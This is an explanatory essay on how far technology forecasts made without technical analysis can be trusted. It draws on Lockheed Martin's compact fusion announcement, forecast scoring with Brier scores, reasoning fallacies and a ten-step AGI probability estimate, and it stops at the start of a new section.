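# How credible are near-term technology forecasts made without technical analysis?

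## What a technology forecast claims and what technical analysis adds

Technology forecasters try to predict when a new machine, material or process will appear, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. The practice is more than a century old. It became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to identify militarily important technologies, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010).

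Company leaders, scientists and investors also issue forecasts directly to the public, and these often name a date and little else. Technical analysis supplies the missing part: what engineers must still achieve, where each component stands and how fast it is improving, and which obstacles are likely. (The stock-market practice of the same name is unrelated.)

A well-known example of a date given without analysis comes from October 2014, when the American aerospace company Lockheed Martin announced a compact fusion reactor. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, and after some sixty years of research nobody had built a reactor that supplied electricity from it. In its press release, Lockheed Martin (2014) put a prototype five years away and deployment "in as little as ten years". The company reasoned that because its design was 90 percent smaller than earlier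 concepts, the team could design, build and test a machine in under a year, and that several such cycles would lead to the prototype. The release contained no measurements and no description of what each cycle had to achieve.

To check the claim, a listener that month could still have asked Lockheed for three numbers: the temperature of the fusion fuel, its density, and how long the machine confined it. All three have to be high enough, and *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains how the Lawson criterion relates them to the energy a plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens) gives back. Reporters asked for the numbers, but Thomas McGuire, who led the project, declined to give them. He said that the team had fired its first machine 200 times with up to one kilowatt of heating and would publish results the following year, according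 to the press coverage collected in Physics Today's *Lockheed Martin claims to be "restarting the atomic age"* (2014).

The design's history was also public. It combined two older kinds of magnetic trap, cusps and mirrors. Researchers had largely abandoned cusps because particles leaked out through gaps between the fields. The most ambitious mirror machine was 54 metres long and cost $372 million. Its owners completed it in 1986 but never switched it on, for budgetary reasons. McGuire responded by putting the cusp inside a mirror. He acknowledged that the magnets would need 80 to 150 centimetres of shielding against neutrons. By some outside estimates, that would make the machine considerably larger than the seven metres Lockheed was aiming for.

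Finally, a listener could have checked the company's earlier promises. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Friday Nuclear Matinee* (2013) reported that in April 2013 the same project's targets were a prototype by 2018 and a commercial system by 2023. Eighteen months later, both dates had slipped by about a year.

### Four claims in one forecast

Popular forecasts often make four claims without separating them: that a technology is possible, that someone will build it by a certain date, that many people will use it, and that it will change society. Lockheed made all four about its project. The 2013 plan was to build a prototype, then a commercial system, and to meet the world's baseload energy demand (the minimum needed at all times) by 2050. In a promotional video, McGuire added that "the true atomic age can start".

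Each claim needs its own evidence. Physics can establish whether a reactor is possible, but when one will be built also depends on money, staff and the number of failed attempts. Wide use depends on price, competitors and regulators, so a fusion plant that worked perfectly could still lose to cheaper electricity. Social change depends on how people use the technology, which is even harder to infer from a design.

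Forecasters can also underestimate a technology. The National Research Council describes early forecasts of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet that underestimated the market because forecasters did not foresee how falling prices and growing networks would make the technology more valuable. Xerox had already shown that a graphical interface with windows and a mouse was possible, but its management did not foresee how it would be used once personal computers spread.

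Because the claims build on one another, confidence in the whole must be lower than confidence in any part. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 90% chance that a compact reactor can work, a 50% chance of a prototype within five years if it can, and a 40% chance of wide use by 2050 if the prototype arrives on time. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%. Proof that the reactor can work would raise this only to 20%.

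### The grounds a forecast can rest on

A forecast is least credible when it rests on assertion alone. Fourmilab, a personal website, reproduces a 1955 remark to the *New York Times* by Alex Lewyt, a maker of vacuum cleaners, that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would "probably be a reality within 10 years". The same month, the head of an American boiler makers' institute suggested that atomic furnaces might heat homes within a few years. The N.Z. Press Association's *HOME HEATING BY ATOM* reports that he gave a price of $1,500 and a size of two car batteries. Such details make a forecast sound as if it came from analysis, but he didn't explain how he arrived at either figure. He also said that the furnace could not explode because it would hold less than a critical mass of fuel. A critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, so the furnace he described would lack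 a reactor's usual source of heat.

Expert judgement adds knowledge of the field. The simplest form is one specialist's opinion, which the National Research Council calls a "genius forecast" and considers particularly vulnerable to bias. Panels dilute individual bias but have other problems, such as a dominant member who sways the rest. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to deal with this. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons, the organisers circulate an anonymous summary, and the experts may then revise their answers, for several rounds. In a 1964 study, RAND used the method to ask experts which scientific breakthroughs were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. A listener can examine the panel's qualifications and, if the organisers publish them, its reasons. However, the push for consensus can bury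 a valuable dissenting opinion.

With a measured series, a forecaster can extrapolate. Moore's law, which projects the past rate of improvement in computer chips into the future, is the standard example. If a quantity doubles every *D* years, the time it needs to reach a target is

*t* = *D* × log₂(target ÷ present value).

A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings, so it takes twenty years if each doubling takes two years and thirty if each takes three. Anyone can check the series, the rate and the target. The weak point is the assumption that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it, since many technologies follow an S-shaped curve that flattens as they mature. In AI, the research organisation METR maintains such a series. It tracks the task horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

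For fusion, too, there is a series to extend. In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) plot the product of density, temperature and confinement time reached in experiments against the date, and do the same for energy gain. Extending those plots would predict when a plasma will reach a given state, but not when a fusion power station will operate. Wurzel and Hsu warned in an earlier paper that the Lawson criterion is only one of many equally important factors in whether a fusion concept becomes commercially viable.

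Feasibility analysis argues from known science that a device can work. A month before Lockheed's announcement a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a design for another compact reactor, which Sorbom, Ball and colleagues (2014), in *ARC*, describe in detail. ARC is a tokamak, a machine that holds plasma in a ring with magnets. The argument starts from a scaling law,

*P* ÷ *V* ∝ β² × *B*⁴,

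where *P* ÷ *V* is the fusion power per unit of plasma volume, *B* is the strength of the magnetic field and β (beta) is the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic pressure. Raising β risks violent instabilities that damage the machine. New superconducting tapes allowed roughly double the field of older magnets, and because of the fourth power, twice the field gives sixteen times the power from the same volume. The reactor can therefore be small.

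Sorbom and colleagues gave the kind of numbers that Lockheed withheld: an average temperature of 14 kiloelectronvolts (about 160 million degrees), a density of 1.3 × 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre and a confinement time of 0.64 seconds. With 38.6 megawatts of heating, the plasma would produce 525 megawatts of fusion power. They simulated how neutrons would pass through the shielding and estimated that the magnets would last at least nine years at full power. They also listed what they had left for later, including the divertor, which carries away exhaust heat and particles. These are design values for a machine that did not exist. A rival physicist could recalculate every one of them, but could not work out from them the year in which such a machine would be running.

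A quantitative model is an attempt to connect such pieces to an outcome. The forecaster writes down the factors that matter and how they affect one another, puts in numbers and computes the result. For a fusion plant, a very simple model might have three stages (a test machine, a pilot plant and a licence), each with a 70% chance of finishing on schedule. If the stages are independent, the whole plan has a 34% chance of finishing on schedule. This lets a critic dispute the 70%, or point out that a funding cut would delay all three stages at once. But the inputs may be guesses, and the arithmetic does not improve them. The National Research Council considers a model's specific forecast less important than how the model responds to changes in its assumptions.

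### Analysis that stays unpublished

A forecaster may have done the analysis and kept it private. Lockheed had reason to keep any analysis private. Power Technology, a trade publication, noted that the company might be unwise to release data its rivals could use. By October 2014, McGuire's team had worked on the project for about four years, Shalal reported for Reuters in *Lockheed Claims Breakthrough on Fusion Energy*, and the company had applied for three patents.

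Some of this work came out later. A technical poster by McGuire, Font and Qerushi, *Lockheed Martin Compact Fusion Reactor Concept, Confinement Model and T4B Experiment*, presented simulations of the magnetic trap and simple models of how well it would hold heat, which the team also used to judge whether a working reactor was feasible. So Lockheed did have some analysis, but its concept depended on a very high β. According to The War Zone's *Skunk Works’ Exotic Fusion Reactor Program Moves Forward*, McGuire had said the reactor should reach 100% or beyond, against about 5% in an average tokamak. The published experiments were at low β. Sullivan and Heinrich, both of Lockheed, presented density and temperature measurements from an initial set in November 2015, a year after the announcement.

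Outsiders can trust a private analysis only about as much as they trust the forecaster's word. The analysis may justify the forecaster's own confidence, but outsiders cannot check it for errors, so they have to rely on the forecaster's record and motives. Lockheed was looking for partners, which gave it a reason to sound optimistic. Some doubters had interests too. PBS's *What to Make of Recent Fusion Power Announcements* quotes a competitor named Jarboe, who said he would need to study the papers on confinement and had not seen any. His request was still reasonable, because published papers would have let people with no stake in either machine decide.

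### Credibility before the date, accuracy after it

A listener can judge a forecast's credibility when it is made by examining its grounds, but can't judge its accuracy until the outcome is known. The National Research Council points out that nobody can know beforehand whether a forecast is accurate, unless it states something already known. It suggests looking at the inputs: whether the data are current, complete and relevant, who gathered them and how, and whether the experts are qualified, unbiased and varied in background. Lockheed's forecast had a qualified expert behind it but otherwise did badly on these tests.

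It was also wrong. By 2017 the prototype had slipped to the mid-2020s, and in July 2019 a Skunk Works executive gave no date, according to The War Zone. Lockheed then cancelled the project before 2021 without announcing it. Trimble reported the cancellation in *Skunk Works Halted Nuclear Fusion Effort Before 2021* after an executive confirmed it.

The MIT design is a useful comparison because it was also given a date. In August 2015 the university's news office wrote that such a reactor might be ready "in as little as a decade". Physics Today's *MIT announces vision for “affordable, robust, compact” fusion power plant* (2015) set that estimate beside Lockheed's claim. The decade ended in August 2025 without an ARC plant. In July 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company developing ARC, was still assembling SPARC, the test machine that comes before it. According to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth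 Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, SPARC was about 80% complete and the company's chief executive promised commercial fusion on the grid in the 2030s. The published analysis gave people good reason to take the design seriously, but much less reason to expect a plant within ten years.

Unsupported guesses sometimes come true, so a single outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster. Measuring accuracy properly requires a set of forecasts.

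### How to score a set of forecasts

The first step in scoring a forecast is resolving it, which means deciding after its date has passed whether it came true. This requires precise wording. Among the forecasts in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to resolve, but a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to resolve because nobody defined "reliable". Vague wording is one of several difficulties in scoring old forecasts. Lockheed's phrase "in as little as ten years" has a similar defect, because it gives an earliest date but no latest one and so, strictly speaking, can never fail.

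Lead time is the number of years between when a forecast is made and the date it names. It should shrink as the years pass, but Lockheed's prototype was forecast to be about five years away in 2013, five in 2014 and roughly eight in 2017.

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true. If two forecasters each make ten predictions and each get five right, both have a hit rate of 50%. But if the first gave every prediction a 90% chance and the second gave every prediction a 50% chance, the first was badly overconfident and the second was perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matched how often the predictions came true.

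The Brier score puts a number on this. For each prediction, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not) and square it, then average over all predictions. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The forecaster who said 90% has a gap of 0.1 on each of the five hits and 0.9 on each of the five misses:

(5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = (0.05 + 4.05) ÷ 10 = 0.41.

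The forecaster who said 50% is off by 0.5 on each of the ten predictions and scores 0.25.

| Stated probability | Came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.41 |
| 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| 10% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.41 |
| 90% for the five that came true, 10% for the rest | 5 of 10 | 0.01 |

A sceptic who gives every prediction a 10% chance does exactly as badly as the enthusiast, who would have needed seven out of ten predictions to come true to reach 0.25. The forecaster in the last row does far better than the one who always says 50%, because good calibration alone does not show which predictions will come true.

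That 0.25 is a baseline, the score of a simple method that a forecaster should beat. Always saying 50% takes no knowledge. A harder baseline might come from extending the existing trend or polling educated non-specialists. Baselines matter because some questions are easy. Open Philanthropy notes that a forecaster can collect correct predictions by saying that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Baselines also matter for bold announcements. If only one in ten announced technologies arrives by its date, someone who gives every announcement a 10% chance scores 0.09. An expert who scores 0.20 on the same list does better than always saying 50%, but worse than always saying 10%, which takes no expertise.

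A forecast can't be scored without a stated probability, and in most of the long-range forecasting exercises that Open Philanthropy examined, forecasters gave little or no indication of their confidence. Lockheed said only that its team "anticipates being able to produce a prototype in five years". No prototype appeared, so the forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.81 if "anticipates" meant 90%, 0.25 if it meant 50%, and 0.04 if it meant 20%.

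## The arguments for distrusting forecasts without technical analysis, and the replies

Lockheed's missed prototype is a single case, so it can't show that forecasts without technical analysis deserve distrust in general. Critics have given broader reasons from psychology, economics and probability theory. Each reason has a serious reply, and several of the replies count just as much against forecasts that a technology will not arrive.

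### Detailed stories and multiplied steps

Each additional thing that has to go right makes a forecast less likely to come true. Yet people find a detailed story easier to believe than a bare claim, so they will tend to believe a vivid forecast more than they should.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman supplied the evidence about detailed stories and named the error the conjunction fallacy. For a 1983 paper, they told people about a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off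 diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was roughly three times as high, even though its scenario required an invasion as well as a break in relations.

In 1955 the head of the boiler makers' institute forecast an atomic furnace and gave its price and size. These details made the forecast more vivid, but each one also gave it another way to be wrong. If a forecast depends on ten independent steps that each have a 60% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If each step has a 90% chance, the chance of all ten is still only 35%.

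Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the other direction, by making an outcome look too unlikely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of the six. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. The article grants that a low estimate in August may have been fair. Silver probably erred by treating the later stages as no easier for a candidate who had survived the earlier ones.

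Treating the steps in a forecast as independent can greatly understate the chance that all of them succeed. Suppose a field is equally likely to be healthy, in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, or stuck, in which case each has a 30% chance. Each step considered alone then has a 60% chance. Multiplying those chances gives 0.6% for all ten, but the correct figure is about 17%, because success at one step is evidence that the field is healthy. After nine successes, the tenth step has about a 90% chance.

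A second reply is that few steps are necessary. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, argues that a technology fails only if every route to it fails. If each of the ten steps has two independent solutions, each with a 60% chance of working, the chance of completing a step rises to 84%, and the chance of completing all ten is again about 17%.

Listing many possible routes to a technology can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that multiplying slightly low estimates over many steps gives a tiny result, even though each estimate looks moderate. Its title points to the opposite error. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one works, and ten give 89%, so an enthusiast can raise the total by thinking of more routes. That total is too high if the routes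 all depend on the same missing material or the same budget, because they are then not independent.

Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, still defends multiplying the probabilities of each step. He used the method to decide whether to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of one's body after death in the hope of later revival. He set his threshold for signing up in advance and wanted the answer to be yes. He argues that someone estimating something large and uncertain has little to go on, and that listing the steps at least forces them to think each one through. That is a fair point, but the estimate is only as good as the probabilities given to the steps, so the method needs testing on a real case.

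### Transformative AGI in ten steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, each estimated on the condition that the earlier ones succeeded. The paper was written for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took "human cost" to mean $25 an hour.

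| Step | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
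| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The contest's judges had put the chance between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. They consider whether they ignored other routes or failed to condition each step properly on the earlier ones, and they deny doing either.

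A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that cheap running costs and mass production of chips go together. The authors agreed, but replied that their 46% for mass production already allowed for this and would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed that the earlier steps succeed. That is a good answer in principle, but their treatment of the later steps is less convincing. They raise the risk of war partly because rivals might attack a country that has AGI, yet the war step comes after cheap AGI, cheap robots and mass production. Much of the danger would therefore arrive too late to prevent any of these, unless an early, expensive AGI provoked it.

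The objection about other routes is stronger. In the Forum's main discussion, a critic called the case "unreasonably conjunctive" because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For instance, five quantities have about a 3% chance of all being above average, but their sum has a 50% chance of being above average, and that may be all the project needs. The critic also thought that AI could automate research first and then help to build the robots. Sanders answered that conditional probabilities already deal with the problem of the five quantities. He agreed that thousands of copies of an AI system could learn in parallel, but expected real-world practice to remain a bottleneck. For example, he struggled to imagine an AI becoming the best swimming instructor by practising on children.

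The 16% for running costs is the lowest number in the table and the easiest to check. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. That much computing would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on 2023 hardware, so costs must fall about 100,000-fold. They expect better hardware to supply a factor of 10 to 100. The rest must come from AI that needs far less computing than a brain. Since they don't know how much it will need, they give equal probability to ten possibilities, ranging from 1/100,000 of a brain's computing or less to 100,000 times a brain's computing or more. Almost ten of the 16 percentage points come from the lowest of these possibilities.

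The paper's 0.4% estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Dropping the five derailments and raising the cost step to 50% gives a total of 3.3%, and also raising the first two steps to 90% gives 11%. The paper is right that a high figure requires optimism about several things at once, but its own figure requires pessimism about several things too, and is far more precise than the guesses behind it.

None of the ten steps has been settled, but some evidence has appeared since 2023. Much of it is in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and RAND researchers checked and revised. It describes leading AI systems as competent in coding, mathematics and medicine. It also cites METR's finding that these systems' task horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR has since measured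 a faster rate for the years after 2024. This evidence favours odds above 60% for the first step, and Sanders had already called such odds reasonable. But the report also records failures on unfamiliar problems and continuing disagreement over whether present designs are sufficient.

They rate growth in computing power and investment among the most robust signals. That growth supports the step on chips and power, and it implies that no war, pandemic or depression had stopped the work by early 2026. No one will know what a transformative AGI costs to run until one exists.

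### Why planned dates slip

People who plan a project usually imagine its steps going as intended. But projects run into illness, failed tests and budget cuts that nobody planned for, and most similar projects in the past ran late. A date based on a plan is therefore likely to be too early. Kahneman and Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in 1979.

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured the planning fallacy in 1994 by asking psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted an average of 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but the theses took an average of 55. The researchers also found that people underestimate their own completion times but not those of others. So the planning fallacy is a better reason to doubt the builder of a machine, such as the head of Lockheed's fusion team, than a commentator with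 no part in the project.

Kahneman recommends correcting forecasts by taking the outside view, which means ignoring the plan and asking how long similar projects took. He learned this while writing a textbook with a team in Israel. The members guessed that they would need another one and a half to two and a half years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later.

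Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a similar example from technology: OpenWorm, a project to simulate a worm with 302 nerve cells and 95 muscle cells, all of which biologists had already mapped. Its leaders expected success by 2014, or by 2020 at the latest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that in 2023 the simulated worm still could not crawl or eat.

The outside view is difficult to apply because forecasters must decide which past cases are similar. To judge whether a new kind of computer could replace the silicon transistor by 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list six major improvements to transistors and count the years from first prototype to mass production. The fastest took about 12 years and the slowest about 40, with a median of about 25. By that standard, a replacement that does not yet exist has almost no chance of being in wide use by 2043. But they also mention a new type of magnetic disk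 head that went from breakthrough to mass production in about five years. They set it aside because changing one material in a disk head is much simpler than reinventing the transistor. They may well be right, but excluding the disk head required the kind of technical judgement that the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary.

A forecaster who wants an early date can usually find a reference class that gives one. For AGI, an optimist can point to the Manhattan Project, which built an atomic bomb within a few years, and a pessimist to more than seven decades of work on fusion power. Forecasters can limit this freedom by choosing the class before they look up the outcomes and by including the failures. The list of transistor improvements does neither very well. Its author chose the first six that came to mind, and all six had reached the factory. Including the ideas that never did would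 make the outlook for a new technology worse.

The outside view is strong evidence when several reasonable reference classes give similar answers. If one class gives five years and another gives 25, the forecaster has to explain which one the new technology resembles, and that takes technical analysis.

### Forecasts that raise money

Exciting forecasts attract more money, staff and attention than cautious ones, so people who need these things have a reason to make them. Reporters are also more likely to repeat them. The forecasts that reach the public will therefore tend to predict breakthroughs too early, even if nobody lies. Some critics add that people like to predict that breakthroughs will come within their own lifetimes.

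Sociologists study this in a field called the sociology of expectations, which Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente reviewed in 2006. In their account, promises about a technology bring together scientists, companies and funders, and influence what each does next. Once others have accepted a promise, the people who made it come under pressure to deliver it. They also discuss the idea that people close to the research know about problems that press releases leave out, and so are often less certain than people slightly further away.

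A forecast can also change the event it describes. Moore's law began as an observation, but the chip industry then used it as a baseline for its technology plans, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match it. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". This makes a successful forecast harder to interpret, because its accuracy may come from the effort it inspired rather than its author's insight. Investors who believe a forecast can pay for another experiment, but their belief can't make hot plasma stay in a magnetic trap. A gloomy forecast can instead discourage investment, and an alarming one can lead governments to slow a technology down.

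A forecaster with a stake in the outcome may still be right. The people with the most to gain often know the most, and they may have seen results that nobody else has. According to Sarma and colleagues, the best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research is in the AI companies' own records. Outsiders who ignored those companies' leaders altogether would miss whatever the leaders have learned from those records.

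How much a statement should change a listener's estimate depends on what the speaker would have said if the facts were different. Suppose a listener gives a company a 20% chance of delivering a machine within five years. If the company would announce success 90% of the time whether or not it is on track, the announcement should leave the estimate at 20%. If it would announce success 90% of the time when it is on track but only 60% of the time when it isn't, an announcement raises the chance to 27%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 6%. Silence or an admission of delay from a company with every reason to boast can therefore be more informative than an announcement of success.

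Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use this reasoning when they quote chip industry executives, who have reasons to sound optimistic, saying that transistor progress is slowing. Sanders himself worked at OpenAI, a company that aims to build AGI, so his low estimate did not serve his employer. But interests are not always easy to identify. Nvidia, whose chief executive is quoted on the end of Moore's law, designs chips and leaves manufacturing to other companies, so it would benefit if transistors stopped improving and clever design mattered more. Intel, which makes its own chips, has been more optimistic about transistors, which also suits its business.

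Private knowledge can also be wrong, even when it comes from insiders with direct experience and no product to sell. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of the time, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

### Probabilities without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection. They recognise three ways to arrive at a probability: counting past cases, as insurers do; working from a tested theory, as physicists do; or, failing those, reporting a personal judgement. AI has never caused human extinction, so there are no past cases to count, and there is no tested theory for calculating how likely it is. The probabilities that experts give must therefore be personal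 judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on them.

They were writing about extinction, but the first two steps apply equally to predicting when a technology that has never existed will arrive. Sarma and colleagues find the same gap for AGI, since nobody can have a record of predicting the arrival of something that has not arrived. A forecaster who does well on precise questions about the next year may do badly on a vague question about the next twenty years.

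The 16% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for running costs shows the problem. They gave each of ten possibilities a 10% chance because they had no reason to prefer one to another. If they had divided the lowest possibility, 1/100,000 of a brain or less, into three and spread their belief evenly over the resulting twelve, the answer would have been nearly 30%. The answer would have changed only because they divided the possibilities differently, not because of anything about AI or computer chips.

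The reply is that people have to decide anyway. A government that can spend $1 million now to avoid a $50 million loss later should do so if the chance of the loss is above 2%. If it does nothing, it is acting as if the chance were below 2%, even if it refuses to state a probability. If it does state one, others can at least dispute it.

Planners can sometimes act without agreeing on a forecast, because some measures are worth adopting whether the chance of an event is 5% or 50%. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with military contingencies, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely they are. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that do some good across a wide range of estimates.

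But sometimes the threshold for acting falls within the range of disagreement. If the money is worth spending only when the probability is above 2%, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% is a reason not to spend it, and the judges' 10% to 45% is a reason to spend it. Budgets are too limited to prepare for everything, so a personal judgement may be the best guide available. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still limits how far such a judgement can be relied on, because a decision that changes when an estimate moves from 1% to 3% depends on a difference that nobody can measure.

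### When the technical objections were wrong

Some of the best-known forecasting mistakes came from scientists who did the technical analysis and concluded that a technology would not work. These cases are evidence against the assumption, which critics of unsupported forecasts may make, that technical analysis would have prevented error.

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in 1901 that a flying machine able to carry a person would need some new metal or some new force. He reasoned that if an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. He concluded that a machine big enough for a person would be too heavy to fly. The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so flying about 1.4 times as fast makes up the difference. Newcomb knew that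 speed could hold a machine up, but in October 1903 he asked how the pilot would ever stop, since the machine would fall as soon as it slowed down. The Wright brothers flew less than two months later with a 12-horsepower engine.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He too had a technical reason. Physicists were then splitting atoms by firing protons at them, and so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of another method. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If one neutron could split a nucleus and release two more, the reaction would keep itself going. A team in Chicago achieved this in December 1942. The novelist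 H. G. Wells, who could not describe such a mechanism, had published a story in 1914 in which scientists learn to release atomic energy in 1933.

Arthur C. Clarke, the British science fiction writer, sorted such errors into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, an expert has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. Clarke's examples include the opponents of flight. In a failure of imagination, the vital fact is still undiscovered and the expert does not allow for that. Rutherford is one of Clarke's examples, because nobody had yet found a self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

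Gwern's essay identifies a mistake that both men made, which was to declare a goal impossible after correctly showing that one way of reaching it fails. Rutherford was right about protons. A critic of the Wright brothers would have been right that their methods would never reproduce the flight of birds, but balloons, propellers, jets and rockets all fly without doing so. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme deliberately pursued several methods at once, so that only one had to work.

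According to Gwern, an argument against a technology is valid in two situations. The first is when a well-tested theory, such as thermodynamics, rules out every route to it. A sound argument against cryonics, for instance, would show that the information in a brain is lost soon after death. It would not be enough to multiply the odds that a particular company survives by the odds that a particular method works. The second situation is when every known version of the technology has to pass the same difficult step.

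Stories about mistaken sceptics are also a biased sample, because people enjoy retelling them and rarely mention the sceptics who were right. Clarke himself sometimes expected too much. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders checked his list of future inventions and found that in 2020 the world still lacked fusion power, weather control and colonies on other planets, among other things he had expected by then. He did reasonably well on personal radios and translating machines.

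Gwern's argument is also stronger about whether a technology will come than about when. If there are five independent routes to a technology, each with a 20% chance of working and each taking four years to test, a government that funds all five at once has a 67% chance of success after four years. A company that can afford only one at a time needs twenty years to reach the same chance. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had the money to try several routes at once, but most projects do not.

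For the same reason, a sceptic who says "not by 2043" has less to prove than one who says "never", and often needs to show only that no existing route is far enough along. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote an executive at Imec, a European chip research centre, who considers it safe to assume that laboratories have already demonstrated whatever kind of transistor or switch the world will use in 2047. They also quote Sayeef Salahuddin, a specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, who doubts that anyone has invented it yet.

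## Old lists of predictions, scored

Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" and Alex Lewyt's prediction of nuclear vacuum cleaners are famous because they were so wrong. Defenders of forecasters can cite Isaac Asimov, who correctly predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Open Philanthropy complains that in most arguments about long-range forecasting, people trade examples like these. We can't tell from a few examples how often forecasters are right, because nobody knows how many forecasts have been forgotten for each one remembered.

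A complete list of predictions is better evidence than a selection of successes, provided that the forecaster wrote the list before the events and the scorer counts every item. If 15 of a forecaster's 300 predictions came true, an admirer could write a chapter about those 15, and readers would need the full list to see that the hit rate was 5%.

### Why old lists are hard to score

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for scored lists of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but could learn little from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague, like the 1964 one about "reliable" weather forecasts. Forecasters that year also expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet made this true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

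Forecasters can deal with vague wording by naming a judge in advance. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users once predicted whether either of two groups would produce convincing evidence by the end of 2018 that its "low-energy nuclear reaction" technology worked. Nobody could define "convincing" exactly, so the question named two people to decide and three physicists to settle any disagreement. Old lists rarely name a judge, so today's scorers have to guess what the forecasters meant.

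Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1980, forecasters expected 400 cities to have more than one million people by 2000. Researchers scoring this forecast found two sources with figures for other years but none for 2000, so they had to estimate from the trend.

Most lists give no probabilities, and words are a poor substitute. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

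The forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies had ever gone back to check their forecasts. Baselines for comparison are usually missing too.

Scorers have to choose rules, which can produce odd results. Mullins (2018), a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast about the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985 therefore counted as wrong by 13 years, because the stations already had them in 1972.

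### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

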